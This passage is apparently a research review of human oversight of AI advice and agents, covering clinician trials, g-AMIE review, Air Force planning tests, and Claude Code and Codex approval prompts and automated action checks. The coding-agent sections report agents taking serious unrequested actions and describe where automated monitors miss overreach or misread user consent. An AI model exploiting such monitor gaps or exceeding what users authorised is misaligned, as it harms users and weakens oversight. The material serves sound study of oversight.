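Software can also choose which arguments to show in each case. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chose which of a language model's analyses to show people who were predicting incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. This selection helped them decide more accurately and rely on the AI more appropriately. But a company could use the same method to steer users towards the option it prefers.

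### When the AI withholds its advice

If wrong advice does harm and reasons can make it more convincing, an agent could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients.

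The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. For each cause, an AI gave a score from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant that the patient probably had it. The clinicians then chose treatments. They all did three cases without AI, then six with it. In those six, one group saw every score. For the other group, the software replaced the scores it judged likely to mislead with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the software judged the score likely to mislead.

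| Outcome | No AI | Misleading score shown | Misleading score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients who needed treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment than they had without AI. They had missed just as many when shown the wrong scores, so withholding them left that problem unchanged. In respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one, which the improvement in overall accuracy doesn't reflect.

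The clinicians had confirmed in advance that a withheld score could mean anything. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or that the scores on screen drew attention away from the missing one. The share of patients missed was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it among clinicians who had used AI before, and 13 points higher among the others. Those who had used AI before were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with AI may not explain the difference.

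The result probably overstates the benefit of selective prediction, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. Software in real use has to estimate which scores are wrong, so it will show some wrong ones. The cases without AI also always came first, so fatigue could explain part of the rise in missed patients. But it can't explain the difference between showing and withholding scores, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random.

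People may read meaning into a risk assessment that an agent leaves blank. If a storage agent warns about only two of three options, for example, the owner may conclude that the third is safe. Writing "not checked" is clearer, but the clinicians also had a clear message and still missed patients. Giving the owner a specific check to carry out, such as opening the online backup, may work better.

### Risk estimates and what happens when they are wrong

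The scores shown to the clinicians estimated likelihood, which is one part of a risk assessment, so the experiment also measured the effect of a wrong estimate. Misleading scores led to about 15 more unnecessary treatments per 100 decisions in which the patient didn't need treatment, and about 10 more missed treatments per 100 in which the patient did. Clinicians made these errors even though they also had the X-ray, laboratory results and medical history. The study doesn't show whether a plain yes or no would have misled them more or less than a number.

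Percentages from a language model need extra caution. In the screening experiment, GPT-4 wrote its reasons first and then gave the probability that an application met each criterion. Lane and colleagues warn that these numbers are not true probabilities, that the preceding text influences them, and that they can change from one run to the next. A statement that deletion carries a "1% risk" may therefore reflect the argument the model just wrote more than any measurement. In the skin study, everyone saw the AI's confidence, so the separate effect of showing it is unknown.

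None of these experiments varied what people were told about severity or reversibility. A calculation shows why both matter. Suppose moving the videos is worth 15 points to the owner, who loses 30 points in time and trouble if the copy fails. Deleting the phone backups is worth 30 points, but the owner loses 1,000 if the online copy is incomplete. The agent states a 1% risk for both actions, but the true risk is 5%.

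| Option | Loss if it goes wrong | Highest acceptable risk | Expected value at the stated 1% | Expected value at the true 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the videos | 30 | 50% | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| Delete the backups | 1,000 | 3% | 20 | −20 |

The same mistake barely affects the first option but turns the second from the best choice into a harmful one. Reading the card carefully doesn't protect the owner, because nothing on it shows that the estimate is wrong. The owner would be safer if the card stated plainly that the deletion is permanent, since that alone is a reason to check the online copy. An agent can also determine whether an action is reversible more reliably than it can estimate how likely a bad outcome is, for instance by testing whether a second copy exists and opens.

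### An option card for the phone backups

The card below is for the riskiest option on the laptop, deleting the backups. The last column shows how far experiments support each part.

| Part of the card | What the owner sees | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the proposal | "Which phone photos do you need to keep?" | Good for catching wrong advice, as in the study by Xu and colleagues; may lower average accuracy, and people may dislike it |
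| Action | "Delete twelve phone backups and free 90 GB" | None needed; this is the choice itself |
| Recommendation | None for this option | Mixed: bare recommendations improved screening for Lane and colleagues, but wrong ones misled people in other studies |
| Fact to check | "Newest online copy: four months old. Open it." | Indirect, from research on the effort of checking |
| Persuasive paragraph | Left out | Fairly good, although step-by-step reasons helped the radiologists of Spitzer and colleagues |
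| Points for and against | "Frees the most space. Some photos may exist only here." | Mainly Miller's argument |
| Likelihood of loss | "Unknown until you or the agent compares the two copies" | Partial: wrong scores misled the clinicians of Jabbour and colleagues, but so did withheld ones |
| Severity | "You could lose family photos" | The calculation above, not an experiment |
| Undo | "Not possible after deletion" | The calculation above, not an experiment |

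The card's parts could work differently together than they did in separate experiments. To test the whole card, researchers could give some owners a card with a false date for the online copy and count how many open the copy before deleting anything. For temporary files, one line stating the space gained is enough instead of the whole card, because programs recreate these files if the agent is wrong.

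## Trials in simulated medical and military work

In most of the experiments so far, people made one judgement at a time, such as a diagnosis or the next tile to save. Professionals who work with an agent often have to decide whether to sign a finished piece of work that contains many judgements. Google has tested this arrangement with doctors. The US Air Force has run trials in which software writes plans for officers to choose from.

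### A medical interview by AI, with a doctor to sign it off

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE with guardrails (the "g"). The system interviews a patient by text but may not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment, tests or lifestyle changes. A doctor reviews the case afterwards and decides what to tell the patient, so the doctor doesn't have to be online during the interview.

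Three programs built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, divide the work:

1. The first conducts the interview. It collects the patient's history, draws up possible diagnoses, asks questions that would tell them apart, and ends by reading back a summary for the patient to correct.
2. The second checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual advice.
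3. The third writes a note with four parts: what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. It then drafts a message that tells the patient the diagnosis and the next steps.

In one scripted case, a 47-year-old woman had burning stomach pain after meals. She didn't mention vomit that looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of bleeding, until g-AMIE asked near the end whether it had missed anything. When she asked whether it could be cancer, the system answered that it couldn't discuss diagnoses and that a doctor would review her information.

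The doctor's review screen has the main complaint at the top, the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. In this form of plan review, the doctor can edit everything except the transcript before sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. Ten doctors helped design the screen, and all of them wanted the transcript to be easy to get to. With it, a reviewer can check a claim in the note against the patient's own words, the kind of quick check a good rationale should allow.

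### Sixty patients, each played three times

The researchers wrote 60 scenarios, half of which involved a condition that British guidance expects physician associates to handle on their own. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a member of each of two control groups. One group was made up of 20 early-career primary care doctors. The other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's oversight. The researchers told both groups to follow g-AMIE's rules, which required them to interview patients by text, give no individual advice, and write a note and a message. Some clinicians still gave individual advice.

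Twenty more experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. Another 19 doctors rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
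| Correct next steps included in the plan | 39% | 33% | 34% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's decision rated appropriate | 50% | 40% | 28% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

An AI grader scored the diagnoses and the next steps against the scripted answers. g-AMIE diagnosed 11 more of the 60 patients correctly than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. All three groups scored much lower on next steps than on diagnosis.

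The acceptance rates are a poor guide to quality. Reviewers accepted g-AMIE's messages exactly as often as those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although g-AMIE's diagnoses were right far more often. They also accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but independent doctors considered only half of the reviewers' final decisions appropriate. In most of the other cases, these doctors thought the reviewer should have edited the message differently.

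Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study of AMIE. The two studies used different doctors, and the comparison leaves out follow-up consultations. Reviewers declined to send 6.7% of g-AMIE's messages. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the average case would take about two-thirds (0.6 + 0.067) as long as a full consultation, and the saving would fall from 40% to about a third. The saving would disappear if reviewers asked to see 40% of the patients.

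Reviewers rated their experience as fair or better in 80% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 65% for the early-career doctors and 75% for the other group. In interviews, seven of them described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, for colleagues and for billing at once. They also wanted options beyond the two offered at the end, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance. The patient actors preferred g-AMIE for listening, showing empathy and putting them at ease. But actors playing scripted conditions, such as an ulcer, don't wait anxiously for a doctor's message, so their ratings are weak evidence of how real patients would feel about an interviewer that refuses to answer the question they came with.

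### What the reviewers' edits did

The independent doctors rated the list of diagnoses in each case before and after the reviewer edited it. The edits improved 4 of g-AMIE's 60 lists, worsened 13 and made the other 43 neither better nor worse. The same reviewers improved 12 of the early-career doctors' 60 lists and 10 of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

These ratings measure diagnostic quality, not harm, and the reviewers' edits lowered them more often than they raised them. The numbers are small, though, and if edits were as likely to help as to hurt, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about 5% of the time. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression towards the mean as a possible cause. A draft that is already good has more room to get worse than to get better, so almost any change is likely to lower its rating.

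Some of the edits had little to do with the diagnosis. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for the list of diagnoses, which could lower a rating without changing what happens to the patient. They also added urgent steps and removed invented or misremembered details. Such details appeared in about 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes and at least as often in notes written by people. One error that could have mattered was in a note that left out pain in the upper right of the abdomen, then listed the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. From their reading of the cases, the researchers judged that reviewers were consistently able to correct such errors. The ratings of diagnoses may not fully reflect these corrections.

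The case of the woman with stomach pain had a mixed result. Her reviewer added safety advice to g-AMIE's message, but the reviewed plan still didn't name a drug and dose to reduce stomach acid or call for a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. The plans from the other two interviews with the same patient included both. The reviewer made an error of omission by overlooking what was missing from the plan.

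These results suggest that a reviewer should treat some parts of a draft differently from others. g-AMIE was strong at diagnosis and choosing tests, and editing tended to make both worse. Its recommendations on follow-up and on when to send a patient for more urgent care were weaker than those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and editing improved the follow-up recommendations. A reviewer might therefore help most by comparing the note with the transcript, adding missing urgent steps and deciding whether someone has to see the patient in person.

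The doctor who signs a diagnosis is responsible for it, so nobody can forbid that doctor to change it. But a clinic could borrow the tie-breaker from the scheme that Cabitza and colleagues simulated. Whenever the reviewer wants to overrule the leading diagnosis, a colleague who has seen neither answer would decide.

All of these results call for caution. The reviewers had no training in the task and did not know whether they were writing for a family practice or an emergency department. They and the raters may have disagreed about the purpose of a good note. The control groups had also never worked under a ban on giving advice. Doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and are used to sharing it, so the ban may have disrupted their interviews. Vedadi and colleagues state that the study probably underestimates clinicians and warn against treating it as a measure of their performance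 in practice. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, which paid for the study.

### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, ran the first study of AMIE in a working clinic. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced its publication in that journal in October. AMIE interviewed 100 adults before urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE itself told the patients which diagnoses were possible and advised them to discuss these with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it. The treating doctor received the transcript and a summary, then saw the patient and decided what to do.

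The watching physicians never had to stop a chat under the study's safety rules. This is reassuring, but a system that needed stopping in 3% of chats would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 100 chats without a stop. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Physicians added or corrected something three times, for instance when AMIE described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six such chats.

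Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, among its top three in 75%, and its first choice in 56%. Researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed it, so it rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list beforehand. Some of the agreement could therefore come from AMIE's influence on the clinicians' diagnoses.

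AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which neither doctors nor patients saw. Raters who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety between AMIE's plans and the doctors', but judged the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of meeting the patient, but a reviewer can also improve the practicality and cost of a machine's draft.

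Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the appointments, and in 16 of these they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's output. The software was separate from the clinic's record system, and staff had to email each transcript. Doctors called the material helpful for preparing in 75% of the other 44 surveys, and in 57% they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The study can't show whether those changes were for the better, because every patient chatted with AMIE, leaving no comparison group. No doctor edited and approved a draft message, so the effect of expert edits on the care of real patients is still unknown. Google has launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care.

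### Choosing weapons in eight seconds

The US Air Force's trials put more emphasis on speed and the number of options. The series, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), takes place in Las Vegas. Software generates *courses of action*, the military term for possible plans, and officers choose among them.

DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, focused only on choosing the best available weapon system for a target the crew had already identified. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this without software, then had two weeks to build tools. In the final demonstrations, crews with the tools competed against crews without them.

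*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an article by Henley from the unit's public affairs office, reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people did. Its accuracy was "on par with human performance". Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. For one tool, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

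Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs DASH, was more reserved. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he recalled that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But he said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". One kind of error was proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans. His figures imply about three times as many options, not 30 times as many, so the two accounts presumably count different things.

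The eight seconds don't include the time spent on that checking. Suppose an officer needs one minute to judge each of the ten options. The decision then takes a little over ten minutes, compared with the at least 16 minutes that people needed to write their own plans. This is a useful saving, but far less than the 99% you would get by counting only the eight seconds. With 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, there are 300 for each problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes, and at 70% validity, 90 of them would be invalid. The software would have to filter a list that long before the officer saw it.

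### Whole plans in DASH 3

In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on larger problems, such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a Navy ship that had lost power. A plan could combine routes, fuel, timing and supporting units. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software produced plans up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97% of the best system's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

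The comparison is between the best of several tools and people in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* gives no score for the other tools. In the article, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team, described further limits. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people, unlike the software, forgot some of what they had read.

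The company with the 97% score had prepared the briefing for its tool by putting all the data into a consistent form and translating the written guidance. The score therefore reflects human preparation as well as the software, though an air force could do the same preparation before a real operation. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

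The general's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 involved weather, which the DASH 3 simulation still didn't fully include. Staff introduced some of its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a plan that ignores cloud might not count as one, since it could be sensible on a clear day. The change from "not completely viable" to 97% may therefore be partly because weather-related mistakes were harder to make or to notice in DASH 3.

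### From good options to good decisions

The DASH 3 percentages describe the options before anyone has chosen one. How much decisions improve depends on how well officers can tell a viable plan from a bad one. Suppose people write three plans, each with a 48% chance of being viable, the software writes ten, each with a 97% chance, and the chances are independent.

| How the officer chooses | Viable choice from three human plans | Viable choice from ten software plans |
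|---|---|---|
| At random | 48% | 97% |
| Always finds a viable plan if there is one | 86% | Almost 100% |

The software improves the decision by 49 percentage points for an officer who can't tell the plans apart, and by about 14 for one who can. Real officers fall somewhere in between, and their ability to tell plans apart may change when the plans come from a machine. In the g-AMIE study, experienced doctors with unlimited access to the transcript still made decisions that their peers often judged inadequate, and the officers in DASH worked under time pressure.

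A viable plan may still be the wrong choice because it uses up a scarce weapon, reveals a position or strikes a target that the commander would have preferred to leave alone. Ohlund wanted DASH 3 to help show such gains and losses, in effect a risk assessment for each option. The published percentages don't indicate whether it did, or whether officers chose differently as a result.

To measure decisions, the Air Force would need to report which plan each officer chose, how long the choice took, and how often officers rejected a bad plan or a good one. Some of these data may exist, since the Air Force's research laboratory recorded the crews' performance and workload in DASH 2. Henley writes that the findings confirmed that AI can speed up decisions. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force again observed faster decisions in a 2026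 test called MASH. Decision speed is a more relevant measure than the speed of generating options, but it would also rise if officers simply accepted the first plan on the list.

Participants' accounts suggest that they edited the software's plans as well as choosing among them, much as the doctors edited g-AMIE's notes. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and as a good starting point to build on. The 97% figure can't show whether any such edits filled gaps in the plans or damaged parts that were already sound.

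## Usage data and a trial from coding agents

The Air Force published little about which plans its officers chose. Coding agents write software and run commands on the user's computer, and their makers can count every approval and refusal. The most complete published figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user for permission before most actions that edited a file, ran a command or reached the network. For larger jobs, it can also write a plan and wait for the user to approve it.

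### What users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which permits almost any action, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere.

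Users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newcomers let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, where a turn is the work the agent does after one message. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). Such interruptions improve the work but may come too late to stop a deletion.

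Users keep the formal authority to refuse any command, but the approval rate alone can't show whether they still have real authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic ran a trial with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the real command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one, which did no damage if approved. Anthropic also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place.

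The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89%. The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a prompt on top of the check adds almost nothing with reviewers like these. Berger and colleagues found a similar overlap in errors, with a second person often making the same mistake as the AI.

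The trial also shows approval fatigue. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so are overrepresented among the testers who got that far. Fatigue also can't explain most of the missed commands, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

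Another cause may be that prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run.

The 13.6% figure probably underestimates how often developers would catch such a command on their own projects, because the testers had nothing to lose and so had less reason to check. On the other hand, developers at work may see hundreds of prompts a day, and far fewer of them are dangerous. Even if developers stopped dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would stop 41%, less than half the check's rate.

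A careful reviewer may do better than either. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode's check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch such actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

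The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the check did worse. This fits the experiments in which written reasons made people more likely to accept wrong advice. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

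A check that stops more commands may also block more harmless ones. In a sample of 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. Suppose 10 in 10,000 prompts are dangerous. Users who stop 13.6% of the dangerous ones would let about 9 through. The check would let about 1 through but would also block about 40 harmless actions. Users who refuse 3% of all prompts would refuse 300, and only 1 or 2 of those would be dangerous. Most refusals in ordinary use are therefore probably for reasons other than danger, such as a change of mind or a better way to do the job.

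### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database. The model also judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

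Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity. These users had real projects at stake, so this result partly addresses the objection to the trial. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work. If people switch to manual approval before working on a live database, more can be damaged in those sessions, which could account for part of the gap. Longer sessions in auto mode would have the opposite effect, since each contains more actions that could go wrong.

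The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall, even though it made up a smaller share of that mode's flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. The grader was also a model, and if it misses the same kinds of harm as the automated check, auto mode will look safer than it is. The field data support the direction of the trial's result but can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

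### Why people reject more plans

Users probably scrutinize plans more closely than individual actions, because they see fewer plans and the plans are written in ordinary language. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and displays of file changes give users the most information, while most prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command. Plans also involve decisions that people are used to making. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

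But nobody randomly assigned the same proposals to appear as plans or prompts, so the gap between the 39% and 3% rejection rates does not measure a difference in attention. A user may reject a plan because of any one of the many decisions in it. Suppose a plan has 16 independent steps, and the user would object to each one 3% of the time. They would then reject the whole plan in 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, of cases without reading any step more carefully. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for a different one before the work begins. To test how well users review plans, researchers would need to plant errors in them, as in the trial of permission prompts.

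Claude Code also offers users several options. When Anthropic classified the reasons Claude stopped work on its own initiative, the most common was to present a choice between approaches (35%). Requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. The figures don't show how often users took the approach Claude favoured.

In a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, fifty professional analysts used a coding agent to analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. For four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The analysts did not know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its preference had no influence.

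The agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Even so, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But the result weakens the case for moving people from single commands to larger decisions, since they may leave those to the agent as well. Herdagdelen and colleagues did not test an agent that lists options without favouring one.

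### Speed and the change of default

In auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers. Anthropic also reports that, among business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more *pull requests*, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into a project. People who adopted the mode early may already have been more productive or had work that suited it, so auto mode may not account for the whole increase. Colleagues also have to review the additional pull requests, which uses up some of the time saved.

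The customers in Vorwerck's article like the change. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, describes it as a weight off employees' shoulders. Anthropic presumably chose satisfied customers, but some still keep control where a mistake would affect others or be hard to undo. One engineer goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and another does so for live company systems. The Garner manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

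Anthropic changed the default in stages:

- **March 2026.** Auto mode became available as an option, while manual approval remained the default, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains.
- **14 August.** New Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise.
- **25 September.** An update extended this to all plans, according to timwei (2026), in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a tutorial on a Taiwanese developer site.
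- **October.** On the 22nd, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. The change therefore reaches people who don't write software.

With this default, a program decides on most individual actions. If it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, some actions don't get automatic approval in any mode, such as deleting folders that the software recognises as critical. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

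### Data from OpenAI and from researchers

OpenAI describes similar habits among users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users tired of approval prompts give the agent full access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python".

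Codex mostly works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can change only certain files and can't reach the network. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. A second agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. Four of the refusals led to a safer alternative, and in the other three, the agent stopped to ask the user. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of invented examples of an agent going too far, close to the 89% in Anthropic's trial.

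These figures show how rarely an agent needs to stop, but they don't measure how well people judge approval prompts. The reported approval rate of about 99% is the automated reviewer's, not the users'. OpenAI also sells a product that is more useful when it interrupts less, so its agreement with Anthropic is not fully independent evidence.

Academic researchers have less data, but they aren't selling such products. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 incident reports and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a real decision; a few reports involved both. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often approval prompts prevented harm.

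In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The paper tests a system that limits each "Always Allow" to a stated boundary, whereas the ordinary version permits everything the agent's tool can do. Participants used "Always Allow" more with the new system, but the permissions they gave were narrower. The system is promising for people who will click the button anyway, although 16 participants are too few to estimate how much harm it would prevent.

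*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated checks missed some actions that went beyond the user's request when that request was deliberately ambiguous. This outside evidence matches Anthropic's finding that its own check often misjudges what the user has agreed to.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

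Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the strongest criticism of current designs in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that using agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. Two of them work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the third at the research institute Data & Society. Users have to pursue their own goals, follow a fast stream of commands and explanations, and judge each request as an expert would. Since most requests are routine, users fall back on quick habits. Over time they also practise the underlying work less, so they are least prepared when a rare, serious error needs their attention. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

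Mitchell and colleagues add that training may make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If a tired user approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim, the developer counts the approval as a success. Further training then favours such plans, and users examine them even less. They present this as a risk and have not measured it in a deployed agent. Auto mode would weaken this loop for single commands, because users no longer approve most of them, but not for plans.

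Anthropic also believes that people pay less attention as they approve more requests, but it responds by asking less often and limiting what the agent can access. It reports that a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The sandbox protects users even when nobody is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues accept some of the same measures, including fixed limits on what an agent may do alone and automated checks before human review, but they would also redesign the human's job by combining several remedies.

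| Remedy | How it could work with a coding agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a view first | The developer notes which files should change before seeing the plan | Buçinca and colleagues found less over-reliance but lower satisfaction |
| Review in batches | The developer checks all the changes from one finished step together | Indirect: users reject more plans than prompts, but no trial has planted errors in plans |
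| Plant errors | A harmless fake command appears among the prompts, and a miss leads to a break or retraining | Anthropic's trial shows that this can measure attention, not that it restores it |
| Take breaks and rotate | Another person takes over after a long session | Testers did better early in a session, but still missed about 83% |
| Practise without AI | Developers regularly write and debug code themselves | Mainly research on older automation |
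| Change the incentives | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving and has no output target | Mainly an argument about motives |

The trial supports the claim that attention fades, but each person took part in only one session, so it can't show a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for a lasting loss on research in other settings, developers' own accounts and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In the usage data, experienced users interrupt Claude more often, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped paying attention, but nobody knows whether they would have caught more errors a year earlier.

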